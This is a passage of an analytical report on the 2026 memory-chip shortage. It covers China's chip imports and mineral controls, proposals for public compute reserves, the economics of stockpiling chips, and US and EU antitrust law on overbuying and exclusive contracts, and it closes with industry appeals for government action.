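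The government's main reason seems to be that Chinese chip designers need customers. Labs that run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips help find and fix faults in its software, and they have less reason to do this if they can get Nvidia's chips. But Chinese chips are weakest at training new models. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who thought Beijing was allowing some H200s in to ease that bottleneck temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

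DeepSeek's experience shows why the government made an exception for training. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but even with help from Huawei engineers it could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware.

The chips warehoused in Hong Kong could be a kind of reserve, since they are already on Chinese territory and Beijing could release them quickly if American sales stopped. But AsiaOne's sources attribute the delay to worries about depending on American technology and don't mention a plan to save the chips for later.

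### China's controls on minerals and AI technology

China can also withhold materials that American companies need. On Akimitsu's concentration index, where a monopoly scores 10,000, gallium production scores about 9,800, graphite processing 8,649 and rare-earth processing 8,100, and China dominates all three. Akimitsu attributes this mainly to where companies have built refineries. Gallium, for example, is a byproduct of common aluminum ores. Other countries could build refineries, but probably not fast enough to help in a sudden cutoff.

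The day after BIS announced the HBM rule, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025. Earlier that year, China had cut off rare earths and magnets. Patel and colleagues report that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart those shipments. If so, China used minerals to win back access to chips. But Lutnick was defending a disputed decision and had reason to present it as a necessary trade.

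In October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, some related to models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could keep using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

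These exemptions cover most foreign uses of Chinese AI, and American labs don't need Chinese models to build their own. The draft therefore gives Beijing much less leverage than its control of minerals does.

### Public reserves of computing power

Other governments could hold reserves of AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known proposal, a reserve that would control how fast AI advances and has little to do with shortages. One government or a group of them would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices, then resell them or rent out their computing power at a pace that depended on how well society was coping with AI.

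In one example, the reserve checks every six months whether AI is advancing too fast. If it is, customers receive half the chips they ordered, and the reserve keeps the other half for at least six more months. In the meantime, it could use them for graphics or less risky AI projects.

This would cost about $180 billion if Nvidia meets its sales forecast for fiscal 2028, since half of six months' orders is a quarter of a year's sales. Sastry and colleagues also warn that the reserve could push up chip prices and give the officials who run it too much power. They present it as an option to study, and they disagree among themselves about which of the paper's ideas are desirable.

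OpenAI's proposal to Congress also uses the comparison with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The comparison fits better here because the proposal is meant to protect the government against a shortage, not to decide how much everyone else gets.

Governments already pay for public computers, on a much smaller scale. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, less than 1% of the number waiting in Hong Kong. South Korea's government plans to install up to 50,000. Researchers and local companies use these machines every day. In an emergency, a government could give the machines' computing time to whoever needed it most, without having bought chips just to store them.

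### Storing chips, oil and metals

Oil and gallium stay useful in storage, but chips lose value as better ones appear. If accelerators lose 30% of their value every year and the money to buy them costs 5% in interest, $100 worth of chips will have cost the owner $105 after a year and would normally be worth $70. Storing them for that year pays off only if a shortage raises their price to at least 1.5 times that $70. If oil's normal price stays the same and interest and storage together cost 7% a year, storing oil for a year pays off if a shortage raises its price by at least 7%.

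| Years in storage | Price rise needed for oil | Price rise needed for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 1.14 times | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 1.23 times | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 1.40 times | 7.6 times |

A government that can buy new chips every year should store very few of them. It would do better to store gallium, because chips need so little of it that a large reserve would be cheap.

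Ordinary memory falls in between. An old type of DDR4 chip was still useful enough in 2026 to sell for more than nine times its 2016 price. A government worried about its carmakers could sensibly keep a reserve of older memory, provided it bought during a glut, since buying in 2026 would have made the shortage worse.

A stored chip loses value because its owner could buy a better one instead, but export controls often prevent Chinese companies from doing that. The price of an H200 server in China tripled from late 2025 to late 2026. On Epoch AI's figures, a 910C made with old foreign parts is also more powerful than Huawei's newer 950, with about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100 compared with 0.5 for the 950.

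Stored parts may also not fit new products. Most of Samsung's stacks were HBM2E with 16 gigabytes each, while Huawei's 950DT needs faster stacks of at least 24 gigabytes. Huawei could use its old stock only by continuing to make an older accelerator.

### What four weeks' notice cost

If BIS had enforced the HBM rule on the day it announced it, and the 7 million stacks from December 2024 had never reached China, Huawei would have had 4.8 million stacks instead of 10.4 million, on Epoch AI's assumptions. After making its 910Bs, it would have had enough for about 330,000 910Cs, little more than half of the 610,000 it built by the end of 2025. The real difference might have been smaller, because buyers who expected no grace period would have bought earlier.

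The stockpile therefore delayed the rule's effect by more than a year. Huawei used that time to design an accelerator that needs no HBM, and CXMT came closer to making its own HBM.

But the controls still greatly limit Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce, but only about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

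Patel and colleagues conclude that Washington should tighten its controls, coordinate them with allies and blacklist CXMT. The evidence for ending grace periods and closing gaps between allies' controls is strong, because so much of the HBM and equipment reached China through them. The case for restricting more products is less clear, because buyers will try to guess what will be restricted next and stockpile it. Besi, a leading maker of machines that join stacked chips, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. The United States does not restrict most of these machines, which Huawei needs for its plan to stack processors. If it decides to restrict them, many will already be in Chinese factories.

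## Competition law and requests for government allocation

A company that cannot get memory because others have bought it can take the buyers to court, complain to a competition authority, or ask the government to redirect some of the supply. The first two options are difficult because competition law rarely treats buying too much as an offense.

### The sawmill case

The leading U.S. precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007). Ross-Simmons had run a sawmill in Washington state since 1962. Weyerhaeuser entered the region's hardwood business in 1980, and by 2001 it was buying about 65% of the red alder logs for sale there. Logs made up as much as 75% of a mill's costs. From 1998 to 2001 log prices rose while lumber prices fell, and Ross-Simmons closed with several million dollars of debt.

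Ross-Simmons sued, alleging that Weyerhaeuser had overpaid for logs to drive it out of business. It pointed to Weyerhaeuser's large share of purchases, rising log prices and Weyerhaeuser's falling profits. The trial judge told jurors they could count it against Weyerhaeuser if the company had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep Ross-Simmons from getting logs at a fair price. The jury awarded $26 million, which the court tripled to about $79 million.

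A more innocent explanation was that Weyerhaeuser had invested over $75 million in its mills and got more lumber out of each log, while Ross-Simmons had apparently invested little. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* adds that 31 alder mills in the region closed in those years, but four new ones opened.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the verdict and set two requirements, taken from predatory pricing law. A plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much for the input that its own product cost more to make than it brought in, and that the buyer had a "dangerous probability" of recovering that loss later by using its power over suppliers to push the input's price down. Ross-Simmons had conceded that it did not meet this standard.

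Suppose a mill spends $75 on logs and $25 on everything else to make lumber that sells for $120. Its rival is less efficient and spends $35 on everything else. If the mill bids the logs up to $90, it still earns $5 and the rival loses $5. The rival may close, but it has no legal claim, because the mill's lumber still sells for more than it costs to make. Only a log price above $95 would meet the first requirement.

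The Court also said that buying too much is economically identical to bidding too much, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the test by complaining about quantities instead of prices. It set such a high bar because high bids usually have lawful reasons. One reason it gave was that a company may buy extra as a hedge against future shortages, which is almost the same argument used to defend AI companies' buying as insurance.

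The appeals court had taken a different view, reasoning that high bids do consumers little good when suppliers cannot easily produce more, as with alder logs. The Justice Department replied that courts should be most careful in such markets, because an honest buyer that expands will also push the price up. Both arguments apply to memory, because its supply is slow to grow.

### Would an AI company meet the two requirements?

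Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides Predatory Bidding Case* concluded that the ruling made it very difficult for plaintiffs to win such cases. Winning would be especially difficult against Nvidia, whose products sell for almost four times what they cost to make. If memory accounts for half of that cost, memory prices would have to rise more than sixfold before Nvidia sold at a loss.

A plaintiff who cites a frontier lab's losses as evidence against it would have to show that the lab's bidding for memory caused them. The cost of research and of serving free users could explain the losses just as well.

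The second requirement is even harder to prove against a lab. Even if OpenAI drove Anthropic out of business, memory makers could still sell to cloud companies, phone makers and carmakers, so OpenAI could not dictate a low price. Nvidia would have a better chance of dictating the price of HBM, which has far fewer buyers, but the makers could switch wafers back to ordinary DRAM if Nvidia offered too little.

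The test also fits the suspicions about AI companies badly. Critics expect a hoarder to profit by selling more of its own products, or charging more for them, once competitors run short, rather than from cheap memory later. The Court acknowledged in a footnote that this could happen where the same companies compete both for the input and for customers. Weyerhaeuser sold less than 3% of North America's hardwood lumber, so it had little hope of raising lumber prices. Nvidia dominates the sale of accelerators, so a plaintiff could argue that the footnote describes its position.

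Some deliberate exclusion would still pass the test. In the earlier example based on Salop and Scheffman's work, the company buys five units it never uses and sells 40 products at 45 each. Each product costs it about 14, including the cost of the unused units. The purchase makes sense only because it hurts rivals, yet the company never sells below cost.

### Contracts that tie up supply

The terms of a contract can be easier to challenge than the size of a purchase. The main precedent on exclusive contracts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tampa Electric Company v. Nashville Coal Company* (1961). In 1955 a Florida utility agreed to buy all the coal for a new power plant from one group of suppliers for 20 years. Shortly before the first delivery, the suppliers backed out, arguing that the contract was illegal.

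In Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal (1961), two lower courts agreed with coal suppliers that their exclusive contract with a Florida power company was illegal. The company's new plant would need a million tons of coal a year by 1961, while the rest of peninsular Florida used only 700,000. The U.S. Supreme Court instead compared the plant's needs with the output of the region where the suppliers competed with some 700 others. Even the plant's highest expected demand was only about 1% of that output. The Court upheld the contract because an exclusive deal is illegal only if it closes off competition in a substantial share of the relevant market.

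The outcome depends on how the court defines the market. Nvidia's contracts may cover a large share of the world's HBM, but they must cover a much smaller share of all DRAM. Nvidia would argue for the wider market because HBM and ordinary DRAM start from the same wafers. A competitor would reply that accelerators designed for HBM cannot use ordinary DRAM instead.

The coal suppliers complained that competing sellers would lose a customer, whereas AMD would be complaining as a competing buyer that had lost a supplier. Its case would therefore probably fall under the Sherman Act, the broader American antitrust law, but a court would still ask how much of the market the contracts had closed off.

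Plaintiffs don't always have to prove sales below cost in these cases. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Eaton, which makes truck transmissions, over its long-term contracts with truck makers, although Eaton had not priced below cost. The contract also doesn't have to explicitly forbid dealing with competitors if it has that effect in practice. But a supplier that promises not to serve AMD is a much clearer case than one that has sold Nvidia most of what it can make.

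A rival could also challenge the clause that reserves the Portsmouth campus for Nvidia's hardware. Based on the power figures for Vera Rubin boards, the GPUs Nvidia expects to sell in fiscal 2028 would need about 17 gigawatts of capacity. Portsmouth has a quarter of that, and Nvidia will deliver the hardware over several years. One such clause probably leaves rivals with enough other customers, but a court could decide otherwise if Nvidia put it in many contracts.

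OpenAI's nonbinding letters to Samsung and SK hynix would be a weak basis for any such claim.

### Abuse of dominance in the European Union

European law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and the EU's courts normally presume dominance above a market share of 50%. A company can also be dominant as a buyer. British Airways lost such a case in 2007 over the bonuses it paid travel agents, whose services it was buying.

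The European Commission also doesn't have to prove that the company could recover its losses, as the EU's top court confirmed in a 2009 case against France Télécom. The Commission still has to show that the conduct could exclude competitors, and the company can defend itself by showing a legitimate need. A chip designer that expected to sell everything it reserved would have a strong defense.

A lab with a small share of memory purchases faces little risk under any of these rules if it acts alone. Labs acting together would face more risk, because American and European law both restrict agreements between competitors even if none of them is dominant. Each lab would rather let another pay to exclude competitors. They could solve that problem by sharing the cost, but that would require the kind of agreement that is easiest to prosecute.

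| Test | Lab with a small share of memory purchases | Chip designer with a very large share |
|---|---|---|
| Overbuying (*Weyerhaeuser*) | Almost certainly lawful | Probably lawful while its profit margins are high |
| Exclusive contracts (*Tampa Electric*) | Lawful unless the contracts close off much of the market | Could be illegal if suppliers may not serve rivals |
| Abuse of dominance (EU) | Does not apply without dominance | Could be illegal if the buying has no legitimate purpose |
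| Agreement between buyers | Could be illegal | Could be illegal |

### What evidence a case would need

The most useful evidence would be the buyer's forecasts from the day it signed. If a chip designer expected to need 100 units but thought it might need 130, an order for 125 would look like insurance against higher demand. An order for 200, with a presentation that counted the accelerators AMD would be unable to build, would suggest that the buyer meant to shut out a competitor. Suppliers' records could then show which requests they had turned down and whether the buyer had asked them to.

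A competitor that sues also has to prove that the defendant caused its shortage, which is difficult when everyone is short. Suppose the defendant holds five units it doesn't need. The plaintiff is 15 units short, and all buyers together, including the plaintiff, are 60 short. If the makers had divided the five spare units in proportion to each buyer's shortfall, the plaintiff would have received about one. Even if the plaintiff proved bad intent, its damages might be tiny.

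### What authorities have examined

The most detailed official study is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. It examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using internal documents that the companies had to hand over. The staff warned that a cloud company with a stake in one lab might limit other labs' access to computing power. They did not say that any company had done so, and they made no finding on whether anyone broke the law.

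One of the cloud companies wrote internally that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs at steep discounts, which was "driving hoarding behavior". The published version omits some of the surrounding text and the names of the company and its customers. Such inside evidence of excess is rare, but the company blamed low prices, which make spare capacity cheap to hold, and the remark does not suggest that the customers wanted to deprive anyone.

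Long contracts can leave small companies without hardware. In another internal document, from 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs in short bursts but "can't commit to long term deals". The companies stopped supplying information in September 2024, so the evidence dates from well before the memory shortage.

Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented in part from the report in January 2025, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became the FTC's chairman days later, which made the agency less likely to act on the staff's concerns.

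Several authorities have looked at Nvidia, mainly as a seller. French officials searched its offices in 2023 in an inquiry into graphics cards. Nvidia has told investors that regulators in the EU, Britain, China and South Korea asked about its GPU sales, its investments in AI developers and how it allocates supply. In September 2025 China's market regulator said Nvidia had violated antitrust law, in a case about its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the US Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena, but Nvidia denied receiving one.

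Questions about allocation come closest to the subject of hoarding, but they concern whether Nvidia favors some customers when its own chips are scarce, not whether it buys memory to keep AMD from getting it.

### Complaints about the memory makers

High prices have also drawn attention to the companies selling memory. *AI memory boom turns price hikes into antitrust flashpoint across supply chain* (Yu, July 2026) describes the strain on manufacturers that have to pay more for memory while fighting price wars of their own. Complaints about prices usually allege that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron agreed to charge more or produce less, while complaints about hoarding are directed at their customers, so proof of one would be little evidence for or against the other.

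Memory chip sellers have been accused of collusion before. DRAM makers fixed prices between about 1998 and 2002, and Samsung later pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a $300 million fine. But a lawsuit over price rises from 2016 to 2018 failed. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that each maker could have had its own reasons to limit production, so their similar behavior was not enough to suggest an agreement.

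The shortage of 2026 is even harder to blame on collusion alone, because demand has grown so much. If the makers are running their factories at full capacity, they are not holding back current output. They could still have agreed to build new factories slowly, but a price increase does not show whether they did.

### The June letter

American manufacturers and retailers appealed to the government instead. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno asked the Commerce Department to put domestic needs first and ensure the car industry was fully supplied, according to *要求内存增产！* (杨宸, 2026). He warned that memory prices could rise by as much as 100% that year, an estimate that proved far too low.

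Nine trade associations followed on June 3 with NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026), addressed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. NCTA represents cable and internet companies, and the other signatories represent carmakers, retailers and medical device makers, among others. The associations argued that AI data centers were taking an enormous share of memory capacity, raising consumer prices and putting production of cars and medical devices at risk. They also said that small federal contractors were struggling to fill government orders.

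The letter asks the administration to ensure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market". Its other requests include more factories in the United States and allied countries, faster approval of redesigned products, and close tracking of supply and demand. It doesn't ask for priority orders, say how much memory AI companies should give up, or accuse anyone of hoarding or collusion.

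The strongest argument for intervening is that industries outside AI can depend heavily on small amounts of memory, since one missing chip can hold up an entire car. But carmakers can afford high prices, so they need the government's help only if they can't buy the chips at any price, for example because memory makers have already promised their output to others.

### The chip industry's reply

SEMI, which represents more than 3,000 companies in the chip supply chain, responded on July 1 with *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). Its members include the three big memory makers (Morales, 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*).

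SEMI warned that interfering with prices or capacity would make the problem last longer. It said memory makers were already running their factories at full capacity and would spend $52 billion on equipment for their most modern type of plant in 2026, 29% more than the year before. It also defended long-term agreements, which it said help makers forecast demand. It said makers were setting supply aside for critical industries, but gave no figures.

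The argument about investment is reasonable, because a maker that expects the government to cap prices or take away its best customers whenever memory is scarce will build fewer factories. But SEMI's members also profit from high prices, and a small, temporary order for carmakers would hardly change the return on a factory that runs for many years.

SEMI also proposed tax credits for consumers who buy certain electronics. These would do little to ease the shortage and might raise prices further. If there is enough memory for 100 laptops and 130 people want one, a $50 credit lets all 130 offer $50 more without adding any laptops, so much of the money would probably go to the memory makers.

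The two letters otherwise largely agree. Both call for more capacity, fewer regulatory barriers, help from trade partners and quicker approval of products that use different memory. SEMI suggested, for example, that the Food and Drug Administration speed up its review of medical devices redesigned to use newer chips.

### What the government could do

| Tool | Effect on total supply | Who asked for it |
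|---|---|---|
| Priority orders, which a supplier has to fill first | None | Neither letter, though Moreno's request came close |
| Allocation of output among groups of buyers | None at first, and possibly less investment later | The June letter hints at it |
| Disclosure of orders and stocks | None directly, but it can expose inflated orders | The June letter asks for tracking |
| Subsidies for factories | More, after several years | Both letters |

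The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress has to renew periodically, is the usual basis for priority orders. Suppose Micron makes 100 units and has promised 80 to data centers and 20 to everyone else. If the government gives priority to an order for ten more units for carmakers, Micron has to deliver those first, and its other customers get ten fewer. Companies that expect more priority orders may order extra to protect themselves.

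Such an order would also reach only part of the market. Micron is the only company that makes memory wafers in the United States, and it has about a fifth of world DRAM revenue. The US government cannot directly order Samsung to change what it makes in South Korea, so it would have to rely on trade agreements or threats.

A general allocation would require officials to decide how much each industry deserves. If they went by requests, buyers would exaggerate, and if they went by past purchases, new companies would lose out.

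Disclosure would cost much less and address the suspicion of hoarding directly. A government agency could collect the orders that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cannot safely compare among themselves, and identify projects that appear more than once. The Commerce Department's 2021 survey was voluntary, but the FTC can compel answers, as it did for its study of AI partnerships. The FTC's findings on hoarding could also give a competitor some of the evidence it would need in court.

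### What happened by December

The administration had apparently issued no priority or allocation order for memory by early December 2026. It put its effort into new factories instead. *US government wants Samsung to make more memory chips in the country* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that Lutnick, who had already threatened memory makers with tariffs, called on Samsung in July to expand memory production in the United States. Progress was slow enough that in September Ferry (2026) asked, in *Memory Chips Are in Short Supply*, why the country was not increasing production.

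The government had already committed billions of dollars in subsidies to memory production, including at Micron, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). The industry mainly asked for an extension of a tax credit for chip factories beyond December 31, 2026. SEMI (2026) warned in July that missing that deadline would threaten billions in planned investment. Senators Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's tax committee, then issued a joint statement supporting the credit, which SEMI welcomed.

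Buying from China would bring relief sooner than any American factory. Apple was lobbying for permission to buy memory from CXMT, according to Morales. But in a letter published in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), two members of Congress, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat George Whitesides, urged Lutnick to refuse such purchases. They accepted that AI's growth had contributed to a global memory shortage, but did not think Chinese chips were the solution.
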